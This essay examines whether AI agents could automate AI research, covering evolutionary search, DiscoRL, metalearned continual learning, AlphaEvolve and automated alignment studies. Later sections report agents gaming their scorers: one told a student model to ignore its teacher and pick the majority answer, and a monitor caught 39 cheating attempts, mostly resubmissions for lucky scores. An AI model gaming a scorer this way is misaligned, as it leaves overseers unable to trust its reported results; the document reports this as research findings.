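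An agent can also imitate learning from experience by keeping a record of its experiments and rereading it. Karpathy compares the text in front of a model to working memory, and what the model learned in training to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. Rereading might work well on a project of a few days, but it will work less well when the record becomes too long or the lesson is hard to put into words. Karpathy thinks people absorb the day's experience while they sleep, and that language models have no equivalent.

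Another slow method is to train a model for one skill at a time. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel's objection was the cost, since each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the next small task would need another round of training. But the same approach might be worth paying for in AI research, where companies already spend billions. A clumsy system too expensive for most jobs might be just good enough to help design a better one.

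But more time does not always make up for less ability. Edgar Dobriban, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, gave OpenAI's models a conjecture about the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit false alarms when researchers test thousands of hypotheses at once. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture in 90 minutes*, GPT-5.5 found no solution after roughly 20 hours of work with several agents, while GPT-5.6 Sol Pro found one in about an hour and a half. This is one user's experience with one problem, but it suggests that extra time may not be enough for a much weaker system to make a much harder discovery.

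The newer model's answer was an unusual combination of known methods, so recombination can sometimes replace deeper originality. The Decoder leaves open whether recombination would be enough to build self-improving AI that generalises well. The AI researcher Richard Sutton doubts that it would, and has founded a company to work on the problem.

### When nobody can write the test

The slow methods and the scorer both depend on some way to recognize success at the end. Djajadikerta argues in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, an essay for Asimov Press, that researchers lack this when a science changes its basic concepts.

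One of Djajadikerta's examples is William Farr, a physician who mapped cholera deaths across London in the mid-nineteenth century. Farr found that the disease killed more people in low-lying districts. These were closer to the contaminated Thames, but he blamed noxious air that he thought collected there. An AI trained on Farr's records might have predicted which neighbourhoods the next outbreak would hit hardest. Djajadikerta argues that it could not have come up with the idea of a waterborne microbe, because nobody had recorded anything like it.

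The example fits a model that predicts from a fixed set of records better than it fits an agent that can run experiments. An agent that studies a neural network can measure almost anything inside it, but it would still need some reason to measure the right thing.

Djajadikerta's argument about judging ideas applies more directly to agents. A system that generates its own hypotheses has to decide which are worth pursuing, and he thinks it has little basis for deciding except agreement with existing science. It can check whether an idea fits established results, or whether a simulated peer reviewer would approve. A new way of seeing the subject would probably do badly on both checks, as such ideas often do with human reviewers.

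One reader of Asimov Press replied that a sufficiently advanced AI could ignore the reviewers and test whether the new theory explained more of the data than the old one. That test would often work, but it would have failed in one case the essay describes. Hendrik Lorentz's theory kept the ether, the invisible medium through which physicists thought light travelled, while Einstein's did without it. At first, both explained the known measurements about equally well. Einstein's proved far more fruitful only over time, as physicists worked out consequences such as the equivalence of mass and energy.

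A preference for simple theories might have favoured Einstein's sooner, and programs can search for simple theories. AI Feynman, which looks for the simplest equation that fits a set of data, found all 100 equations in a test based on Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software found 71. But people had chosen the variables for it and already knew the equations. Simple theories can also be wrong, such as J. J. Thomson's model of the atom as a positive sphere with electrons scattered through it. Djajadikerta concludes that nobody yet has an adequate rule for telling which new theory will succeed. He thinks that, for now, people and AI may find useful analogies between fields fastest by looking for them together.

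AI research has an advantage over physics here because a new learning method eventually produces a working system, and people can see what it does. But the first version has to compete with methods that thousands of people have refined, and a scorer might have rejected the good ideas of the 1990s just as people did.

Researchers also have to decide what the system should be able to do. Patel lists general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning as abilities that people once thought would be enough for AGI. Models have made great progress on all of them but still can't automate 95% of knowledge work, his own standard. He predicts that by 2030 models will also be much better at continual learning, and that people will then notice something else is missing. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* compares this pattern to video games, where each year's graphics looked real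 until a newer game made the hair look cartoonish.

If that continues, any test that people write for *C* today will reflect only their current understanding of the gap. Agents might find a method that passes, and months of use would then show what the method still couldn't do. People would write a better test and the agents would start again. Agents could make each round shorter, but people would still have to notice what the last test had left out.

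## Can a search find a capability that the searcher lacks?

The critics assume that finding the missing capability *C* takes at least one step that only a researcher who has *C* can take. Natural selection is a counterexample, since it produced human minds without having one. Two recent searches in machine learning did something similar on a far smaller scale. One produced a rule for learning from reward, and the other produced a way to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones.

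### Evolution

Evolution needs variation, inheritance and selection, but no foresight. Organisms differ, they pass some of the differences to their young, and differences that lead to more offspring become common.

A search can find a capability that the searcher lacks because selection keeps partial successes. Suppose an ability needs ten parts, and each random change has a one-in-a-hundred chance of supplying a given part. Getting all ten at once would take about 100^10, or 10^20, tries. If each part is useful by itself, selection can keep it as it appears, and the search takes only about 10 × 100 = 1,000 tries. But if the parts are useless until all ten are present, the search again takes about 10^20 tries.

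The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers can probably do so too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine this argument in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, partly by estimating how much computing power it would take to repeat evolution. They put the number of neurons alive at once at about 10^25, a deliberately high figure that allows 10^24 for insects and the rest for other animals. A very simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 calculations a second. Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year means running the simulation a billion times faster than life, so the computer would need 10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9 = 10^37 calculations a second. Models of neurons vary enormously in detail, and the full range Shulman and Bostrom give is 10^31 to 10^44. The fastest supercomputer at the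 time could do 10^16.

An engineer could skip much of this. A lot of natural selection went into things like the contest between immune systems and parasites, and it often worked against intelligence because the extra energy or slower growth outweighed the benefit to the animal. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste would probably reduce the computation by many factors of ten, but they can't say whether by 5, 10 or 25, so the estimate is almost useless for planning. Starting from 10^37, a reduction of 25 factors of ten would put the search within reach of an ordinary graphics card, while a reduction of 5 would leave it far beyond any existing computer.

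The estimate also assumes that evolution would usually succeed. We can't simply infer this from our own existence, because we could only exist on a planet where it did succeed. Even if intelligence evolved on just one in 10^1000 planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would observe that evolution had succeeded there. This is an observation selection effect, and philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is evidence for theories on which there are many observers like us, which makes easy evolution overwhelmingly likely, almost regardless of the biological evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were a random draw from the observers who exist. We then can't learn how hard intelligence was to evolve from the fact that we exist, and have to look for evidence that our existence doesn't guarantee.

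Clever animals outside our line of descent are evidence of this kind. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses, crows and elephants independently developed complex learning, memory and tool use. We would be here whether or not octopuses could learn, so the selection effect can't explain why they do. But the selection effect could still hide enormous luck in what all these animals inherited, including nervous systems, which evolved only once.

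The timing of evolution is also evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve. If intelligence required many very unlikely steps, then on the few planets where it appeared, it would usually appear near the end of the planet's habitable period. Earth may have had about 1.1 billion habitable years left. Shulman and Bostrom cite a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that, with seven such steps, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so this early. The same model suggests at most one such step in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

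Evolution shows that a search can find an ability the searcher lacks, but it doesn't show that a laboratory could carry out such a search. If evolution succeeds on only one planet in 10^1000, the same method would not help a laboratory such as OpenAI.

### A network that teaches other networks

Unlike natural selection, engineers can select for exactly what they want. In reinforcement learning, a network tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its weights to earn more. An update rule determines these adjustments, and people have usually written that rule as an equation. A well-known example is DQN, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring. After each move, it shifts its estimate toward the reward it just received plus the estimated value of its new situation.

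Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, the project page for their paper in *Nature*, describe how a team at Google DeepMind replaced the equation with a second network, the meta-network. Their method, DiscoRL, works like this:

1. Many learners, each a network of its own, play different games. Besides choosing actions, they produce extra predictions to which nobody has assigned a meaning.
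2. The meta-network reads each learner's actions, rewards and predictions, and produces targets for what the learner's outputs should have been.
3. Each learner adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets.
4. The program measures how well the learners now play, and works backward through their adjustments to calculate which small change to the meta-network would have made them play better.
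5. It makes that change and repeats the process. All the learners share one meta-network, so the rule has to work across many games.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so its targets are useless at first. In *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), an independent researcher's small rerun of the procedure, learners that followed an untrained meta-network scored about the same as players choosing actions at random.

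DeepMind's team first trained a rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections of games not used in training. They then trained Disco103 with those collections added and tested both rules on three further games, including the dungeon game NetHack. Oh and colleagues report that the discovered rules beat or came close to the best existing algorithms on several hard benchmarks, and that training on more games, and more varied ones, improved the results. Some of the predictions without an assigned meaning had also become useful for anticipating events such as large rewards, and how uncertain the learner would soon be about its next actions.

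People chose the games, the rewards, the network designs and the meta-network's inputs in advance. They also supplied the method for improving the meta-network, gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts weights in whichever direction improves the score. So although the learners began without a working update rule, the search as a whole already contained a very good learning algorithm. In DiscoRL, one kind of learning found a better version of another, which is less surprising than learning emerging from nothing.

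The discovered rule also does not learn from few examples. Gaspard notes that learners in DiscoRL's training ran for 20 million to 200 million steps, and that Disco57 reached its best form after about 34 billion steps in total. Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's AI processors.

Gaspard later tested whether people need to design the games by replacing them with sixteen defined by randomly generated networks. After about 225 million steps, the resulting rule beat an untrained one on all 26 test games. On the training games it achieved most of DQN's advantage over random play, but DQN did better on all six human-designed tasks. This was a single run with a tiny budget, so random games might still be able to produce a competitive rule. Gaspard also kept only the games on which a variant of DQN could learn something, so they were not entirely random.

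Disco103 itself beat DQN on only two of Gaspard's six human-designed tasks. The learners were much smaller than DeepMind's and read the Atari machine's memory instead of the screen, so this is not a failed replication, but it does suggest that the rule's advantage depends on conditions like those of the original search.

Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, had Disco103 train a learner alongside a partner that was also learning, another condition that the original search never included. In short runs of a navigation task, the pair's score rose, but the Disco103 learner itself became slightly worse, as Luo and Li found when they paired it again with the untrained version of its partner. In a cooking game, however, Disco103 learners scored over three times as much with unfamiliar partners as learners trained by a standard hand-designed method.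 The discovered rule is fairly general, but nobody could have known beforehand where it would fail.

### Learning not to forget

The search most relevant to this debate began with networks prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge. When a network trains on task A and then on task B, the learning algorithm changes any weight if doing so reduces errors on B, including weights that A relied on, and nothing in the training on B restores them.

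A network that forgets one task after learning another usually has enough capacity for both, since it can often learn both if it sees their examples mixed together. In *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) therefore attribute the forgetting to the learning algorithm, which takes no account of earlier tasks. Other researchers had designed remedies by hand, such as elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Irie and colleagues instead used a search to find a remedy.

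Their network rewrites some of its own weights as it reads labelled examples. During training, it reads a series of images from task A and then a series from task B. Gradient descent then adjusts the starting weights, which determine how the network rewrites itself the next time. Training therefore searches for a learning algorithm, a process researchers call metalearning.

To say what the algorithm should achieve, Irie and colleagues minimise the sum of three terms:

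loss = −log *p*(A | A) − log *p*(B | A, B) − log *p*(A | A, B)

Here *p*(A | A, B) is the probability that the network assigns to the right label for a new image from task A after it has studied A and then B. Each term approaches zero as its probability approaches 1. The terms *p*(A | A) and *p*(B | A, B) reward the network for learning each task when it comes up, and *p*(A | A, B) rewards it for still knowing A afterward.

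When Irie and colleagues left out the term for remembering the first task, the search found networks that forgot it. After these networks studied the second task, their accuracy on the first fell to about 20%, no better than guessing among five labels. Forgetting got worse during training as the networks became better at learning new tasks. Networks found with the term included kept what they had learned.

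Irie and colleagues then tried the method on Split-MNIST, a standard test that divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs and presents one pair after another. In the easier version, the network only has to identify which member of a pair an image shows, while in the harder version it has to choose among all ten digits. None of the methods in the table may store old examples to train on again later.

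| Method | Accuracy, which of the pair | Accuracy, which of ten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 63% | 20% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 59% | 20% |
| GeMCL, an earlier metalearned method | 64% | 79% |
| Irie and colleagues' method | 85% | 84% |
| All pairs at once | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A network that recognizes only the last two digits it was trained on would score about 20% on the harder version, so the network trained with ordinary gradient descent seems to have lost nearly everything else. The metalearned network had never been trained on these digits. It had been trained on other images, and then on sequences of five tasks with handwritten characters from many alphabets.

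Irie and colleagues did not know how to write this learning algorithm, and they found it very hard to interpret even after the search produced it, partly because it was spread over 128 changing weight matrices. To that extent, the search found something the searchers lacked. But they knew that forgetting was the problem, and they could measure it exactly.

The experiments were also very small, with images of 32 by 32 pixels and a handful of labels. Irie and colleagues later added a vision network already trained to recognise many kinds of image, and tried simplified versions of two harder tests. Their method scored 68% and 62% on these, while two human-designed methods that also started from a trained vision network scored between 81% and 88% on the full versions. It performed poorly on some tasks even in isolation. Adding many more labels would require much longer training sequences, and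 the algorithm works only in the network design in which it developed.

*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, takes a different approach to continual learning in language models. Yang expands a small collection of documents into a larger, more varied body of synthetic text, so that a model can absorb the documents' contents into its weights. In another chapter, an AI system searches through more configurations of learning algorithms than people could explore by hand.

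### What the searches needed

Each search had a measurable proxy for the capability, a search space that contained a solution, and trials that took few enough resources to run as many as necessary.

A search is likely to need fewer trials when it scores a better stand-in for the capability. Natural selection rewarded having offspring, which is only loosely connected with intelligence, and its search took hundreds of millions of years even after nervous systems had appeared. Irie and colleagues scored almost exactly the ability they wanted. But a precise score is dangerous if it leaves something out, because the search may improve the score at the expense of whatever is missing from it. Irie and colleagues' forgetful networks are a small example of the problem with tests for *C*, which is that people have to notice what the last version of the test omitted.

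It is harder to know whether the search space contains a solution. DeepMind's team let learners make predictions with no assigned meaning so that the search could find new kinds of prediction. If they had allowed only the kinds that existing algorithms use, no amount of computing would have produced others. But a larger space usually takes longer to search. Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, an earlier project, saved time by starting from human-designed rules such as DQN and mutating them. It found good candidates after 20,000 to 50,000 mutations, in about three days on ordinary processors. However, a search that starts from known algorithms will probably find similar algorithms first.

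A solution also has to be reachable. If small changes don't improve the score until everything is in place, neither mutation nor gradient descent can be guided by the score, and the search can succeed only by luck.

The cost of each trial matters most for language models. Disco57's 34 billion steps amount to at least 171 learner lifetimes, since each learner lived for at most 200 million steps. If finding a better way to train language models took the same number of trials, it would cost about $17 million at $100,000 per trial and $17 billion at $100 million per trial. A large laboratory could easily pay $17 million but would hesitate to spend $17 billion. The search is therefore much more practical if results from small models can predict which methods will work in large ones.

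### Which missing capability fits?

Learning from experience fits these conditions best. A researcher can give a system five examples of a new task, measure how well it does, test it again after it has learned ten other tasks, and use both scores directly in a training objective. The evidence from evolution is also strongest for this capability, because sophisticated learning evolved several times from very simple nervous systems. It is less clear whether a search can find human-level learning at a feasible scale. Irie and colleagues' results on harder images show that a learning algorithm can do very well on a small test and then fall behind on a larger one.

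A system could practise part of research judgment by predicting which of several finished experiments had worked, and a program could score its answers immediately. But records of past experiments cover only those that somebody chose to run, and they rarely show whether an abandoned line of research would have succeeded with another six months' work. Scoring judgment over whole projects would require running them, including many that looked hopeless. This is practical if a project takes an afternoon on one processor, but not if it takes a year and a large share of a company's computing.

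Originality has no good stand-in. A program can measure how much an idea differs from everything in print, but random text would also score well. Evolution isn't much help as a precedent either, because only one species does science. Shulman and Bostrom point out that human-level intelligence might have evolved again if people hadn't already taken over the niche, so its uniqueness doesn't prove that it was hard to reach. But without a second case, we can't rule out extraordinary luck.

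A search can nevertheless find something original without scoring originality. DiscoRL's meta-network came to use new kinds of prediction because they helped the learners play better, although nobody rewarded it for inventing them. Similarly, a search that scored only memory and speed of learning might find an unfamiliar method of continual learning, even if the system running it had never had an original idea. That would be enough if continual learning is the capability AI lacks. If AI lacks originality, the search would instead have to produce a system that keeps having good ideas about problems for which nobody has written a score.

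In both machine-learning searches, people had already decided what to look for. This fits better with the claim that AI can speed up human researchers than with the claim that it could find *C* alone. To get the same result without Irie and colleagues, an automated researcher would have had to notice that forgetting was the problem and think of adding a term to measure it.

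## What have AI agents discovered when results can be scored automatically?

Irie and colleagues could measure forgetting exactly, so a program could search for a remedy. Language-model agents can run such searches too. Since 2025, they have found faster code, more efficient schedules, mathematical constructions and better ways to train AI models. People chose the problems and, in most cases, also built the scorer.

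### How AlphaEvolve works

Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It searches for algorithms by rewriting programs, and it produces ordinary code that an engineer can read, whereas DiscoRL's search produced a neural network.

An early use, which Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes, was to help assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A search of this kind works like this:

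1. A person describes the problem, supplies a simple program that already works and writes a scorer. For data centres, the scorer could replay a month of past jobs in a simulator and measure how much capacity went unused.
2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better programs so far and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model reads the prompt and proposes changes to the code. Google DeepMind used two of its Gemini models, a fast one to try many ideas and a more powerful one to suggest better ones.
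4. The scorer runs each new program and grades it.
5. The best programs go into a database, and the next round starts from them.

If the system kept only the top program from each round, the search could get stuck on variations of one early success. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system therefore also keeps programs that differ in, for example, length and complexity.

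The language model makes this far more efficient than random mutation. Nearly all random changes to a program break it, but a model trained on a lot of code can generate changes that run and that draw on known algorithms.

Writing the scorer can be the slow part. Users normally provide it themselves, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Google DeepMind could set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, describes many months of effort to find the constraints and rewards that led the system to valid solutions. A first attempt may take only a few hours, and people may then find that they have rewarded the wrong thing.

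### What AlphaEvolve found

Some of the 2025 discoveries made AI cheaper to develop. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made one kernel (a small program that runs on the processor) 23% faster. That speedup produced the 1% cut in training time that Whitfill and Wu cite. The two figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so speeding it up could never have saved more than that. AlphaEvolve also made an implementation of FlashAttention, a kernel used in transformers, up to 32.5% faster. AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs had been running for over a year when the system was announced, and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide.

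Google DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. In one case it set a record by arranging 593 spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central sphere without overlapping.

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2-by-2 matrices with seven such multiplications instead of eight, so applying it twice handles the 4-by-4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve started from a bare outline of a program that searches for such algorithms and redesigned large parts of the program over 15 successive changes. The improved program then found the 48-multiplication algorithm. This is a small example of an agent improving a method of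 discovery, although people had decided what the method should discover.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published a year later, reports that the system found better rules for managing cached data in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. It also helped mathematicians such as Terence Tao solve some of the problems posed by Paul Erdős. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve for Google's cloud customers in December 2025, and general release followed in July 2026.

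The company that sells AlphaEvolve reported these successes, but others can reproduce the approach. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

### Ten problems in computer systems

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), an independent group at Berkeley, reported both failures and successes in *Let the Barbarians In*. They tested three open-source systems similar to AlphaEvolve on ten problems about making computer systems faster or cheaper. They chose the problems, mostly from published research, and set up a simulator or test for each. Every run had 100 rounds, and they repeated each experiment three times with GPT-5 and with Gemini 3 Pro. The reported runs took one to eight hours and cost no more than $30.

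The largest gain was in balancing the load on AI processors. Some language models consist partly of many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each word. The most heavily used experts need copies on several processors, so a program must repeatedly calculate how many copies of each expert to make and where to put them. An agent found a program that does this 13 times faster than a company's own version and balances the load equally well. This calculation is only a small part of the language model's work, so the model itself doesn't run 13 times faster.

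In another run on the same problem, an agent borrowed Alexander Hamilton's method for allocating seats in a legislature. The method is centuries old, but a specialist in processors might never have thought of it. Suppose there is room for ten copies, and three experts receive 47%, 36% and 17% of the traffic. Their exact shares are 4.7, 3.6 and 1.7 copies. The method rounds these down to 4, 3 and 1, then gives the two remaining copies to the experts with the largest fractions left over, for a final count of 5, 3 and 2.

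The savings on cloud computing are less clear. Cheng and colleagues say that an agent saved roughly 35% more than an expert's method for using spot instances, which are cheap machines that the cloud provider can take back at any time, but the figures in their detailed results are smaller. For jobs spread over several regions, the cost was 26% lower than with a method designed for a single region. Within one region, the savings were up to 16% greater than with the best published method, and 7% greater on average. The agents found no improvement on one of the ten problems, moving data cheaply between cloud providers, where even the best average result with GPT-5 cost about 10% more than the human design.

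Most of the scores came from simulators, so some of the gains might shrink in real use. The time that agents can save is also limited. In *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, 31 PhD students estimated that they spent about 42% of their time designing and evaluating solutions. If agents did both instantly and people did everything else as before, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 1/0.58, or a factor of about 1.7. The agents don't help people choose a problem or build a scorer. They are improving quickly at the part they can do, though. The best gain on the load-balancing problem was a factor of 5 in the earlier version and 13 in the later one.

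### Faster code at AI companies

AI companies have been using similar methods on their own models. OpenAI reports in *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels that run its models for users. It credits these rewrites and the model's other kernel improvements with cutting serving costs by 20%. OpenAI had specifically trained the model to write kernels, and it built separate tools to check that the new ones gave correct results.

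GPT-5.6 Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on a smaller model that helps it answer faster. The small model guesses the next few words, and the large one checks them all at once and keeps the ones that pass. Better guesses mean fewer slow passes through the large model, which gives the agent a simple score to improve. The changes improved the efficiency of text generation by more than 15%. These are all the company's own figures, but they come from a system in use at full scale.

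Such savings could free processors for the search for a missing capability. If a company used half of its processors to serve users and half for experiments, a 20% cut in the processors needed to serve users would free a tenth of the total. Giving those processors to researchers would increase experimental compute by a fifth, though the company might instead use them to serve more customers.

Anthropic tests each new model on the same task, speeding up a program that trains a small AI model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the original program 4 times faster.

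Claude's progress over the year is striking because the task stayed the same. The comparison with a person is only rough, though, since someone given a month would presumably get well past a fourfold speedup. The gain also depends on how inefficient the original program was. Anthropic's engineers have already optimised the code that trains its commercial models, so Claude could not make that code 52 times faster.

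### Can a weak teacher train a strong student?

The agents in the next two projects looked for new ways to train AI models, which is closer to the search for a missing capability. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents worked on how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

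The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

score = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best possible accuracy is what the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the best possible is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the score is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents had more working time, about 800 hours in total, while two people working eight-hour days for a week would have had 112. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some of the gain may come from keeping lucky results.

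The agents' methods mostly combine known techniques in unfamiliar ways. One method, which scored 0.75, trains the student on only half of the examples. It chooses them partly by checking whether the weak teacher gave the same label to other examples that the strong model represents similarly. Wen and colleagues call this method alien, but describe most of the ideas as simple and intuitive.

The researchers then tried two of the methods on new kinds of task. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at code. A test on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, produced a gain of half a point, within the margin of error. In its summary, Anthropic calls the method used in that test the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that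 had scored 0.78, so the 0.97 method may still be untested at that scale.

Anthropic suggests that the number of ideas might make up for agents' lack of research judgment. The experiment partly supports this, but people also helped by starting each agent in a different direction. Without that help, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and achieved a little under three times the human score, instead of more than four times. Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. The researchers had to find and disqualify such entries.

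### Agents against 28 researchers

In a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier work, proposed methods and tested them on a small open model. Each test allowed about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

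The scorer was harder to exploit than a single test because it took the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five public benchmarks. If a method closed 60% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 40%, but the geometric mean would be zero. The scorer also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten behaviours, the best methods worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These gains carried over to larger models better than those in the weak-to-strong study, though the difference in size was smaller.

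Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. But people had to submit their proposals without testing them, while the agents could learn from each result. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it overstates how well their method works. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. A fairer test would let people revise their ideas too, or compare their proposals with the agents' first attempts.

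Starting the agents from human proposals did not improve their results. The agents may still have needed human ideas, because the survey they read was full of them. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were variations on one published approach. The agents produced more unusual methods when a second model rejected proposals that weren't novel enough. In a separate audit, the more novel method worked much better against power-seeking but worse against sycophancy.

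The study also included a model close to commercial scale. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. However, the agent had optimised its data for that audit, whereas Anthropic's training had to cover much more than the ten behaviours.

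A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often when an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. People first had to identify each problem and find a test for it, as in Irie and colleagues' search. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research have no such test, and that automated work on them could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice.

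### New methods or better tuning?

Agents can build part of the scorer when people have already published a suitable measure. In *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026), agents read recent AI papers, reproduced the results and then tried to beat them, using a scoring scheme that one agent had drawn up from each paper. They improved on the methods in 105 papers, by nearly 10% on average, in about five hours per paper. Li and colleagues say that the changes included new designs as well as better settings. Some of the gains may hold only on the tests that the agents were optimizing for.

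People decided what to work on in every case in the table, although in AutoSOTA they did so by selecting the papers.

| Case | Who built the scorer | Did it work at larger scale? | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Its users | Yes, in Google's data centres and training runs | New algorithms in mathematics, mostly better versions of existing code elsewhere |
| Computer systems | The researchers | Unclear, since most tests used simulators | New combinations of known techniques, and some tuning |
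| GPT-5.6 Sol's kernels | OpenAI | Yes, in daily use | Better versions of existing code |
| Anthropic's training code | Anthropic | Unclear, since the test trains a small model | A faster version of an existing program |
| Weak-to-strong training | The researchers | No measurable gain on Sonnet 4 | New combinations of known techniques |
| Reducing bad behaviour | The researchers, from public benchmarks | Yes, on models up to 4.7 times larger | Mostly variations on published methods |
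| AutoSOTA | An agent, from each paper's own measure | Unclear | Tuning and some redesign |

New methods can be hard to distinguish from better-tuned ones. Hamilton's method already existed but was new to load balancing, and much human research likewise applies known methods to new problems. Still, none of these results changed how AI researchers work in the way the transformer did.

### Cheaper, or newly possible?

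None of these searches is known to have produced an ability that the agent itself lacked. The work on kernels and training code let companies run or train the same models for less. The agents that reduced bad behaviour made models more reliable, but on Opus 4.8 they fell short of what Anthropic had already achieved.

In one narrow case, a search turned a weak ability into a strong one. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve a neural network that plans how power should flow through an electricity grid. The share of cases in which the network found a workable plan rose from 14% to over 88%. However, a program can check whether a plan respects the grid's limits, and only the specialised network gained the ability.

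Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, divides research taste into two parts. Generative taste is how often a system proposes something new before it sees any score, and evaluative taste is how closely its scores match real quality. In these experiments, people provided most of the evaluative taste by building the scorers. The results show that agents can use this judgment well, but they are weak evidence that agents could supply it themselves.

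The weak-to-strong project comes closest to addressing this. Anthropic chose the problem partly because a method that worked on many kinds of task could help train agents to judge work that no program can score, such as a research plan. Agents with poor judgment would then have helped to create agents with better judgment. Such a method would have to work on large models and on questions without clear answers. The one Wen and colleagues tried on Sonnet 4 made no measurable difference. They suspect they drew out the large model's own opinions too crudely for the method to use, and they have yet to try several better ways.

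## Can AI systems produce original ideas?

When agents have a scorer, they mostly find new combinations of known techniques. Whether these count as original depends on which of two senses of the word we use.

Some original ideas combine known parts in a new way. The transformer was largely one of these, because researchers had already added attention to earlier networks that processed text word by word. Attention is a mechanism that lets a network pick out the relevant words in a passage.

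The other kind introduces a concept or a question that people didn't have before. In 1948 Claude Shannon defined the amount of information in a message as a number that does not depend on what the message means. This gave engineers their first precise way to ask how much information a noisy telephone line can carry. Even this concept had known parts, since Ralph Hartley had proposed a simpler measure in 1928, so the two kinds differ in degree.

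If the missing idea in AI resembles the transformer, a system that is good at combining existing ideas might find it. If it resembles Shannon's definition of information, the system would have to notice that something is worth defining before anyone asks for a definition.

### How researchers measure originality

Researchers check whether an idea is a new combination by comparing it with existing work. A program can turn two descriptions into lists of numbers and calculate how similar the lists are, or count the short sequences of code that two programs share. Experts can also rate an idea's novelty, which is slower but can catch an old idea described in new words.

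*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) instead compares a collection of AI ideas with the ideas in published papers. This can reveal repetition that ratings of single ideas miss. A hundred proposals might each look new to a reviewer who sees only one, even though all hundred use the same trick.

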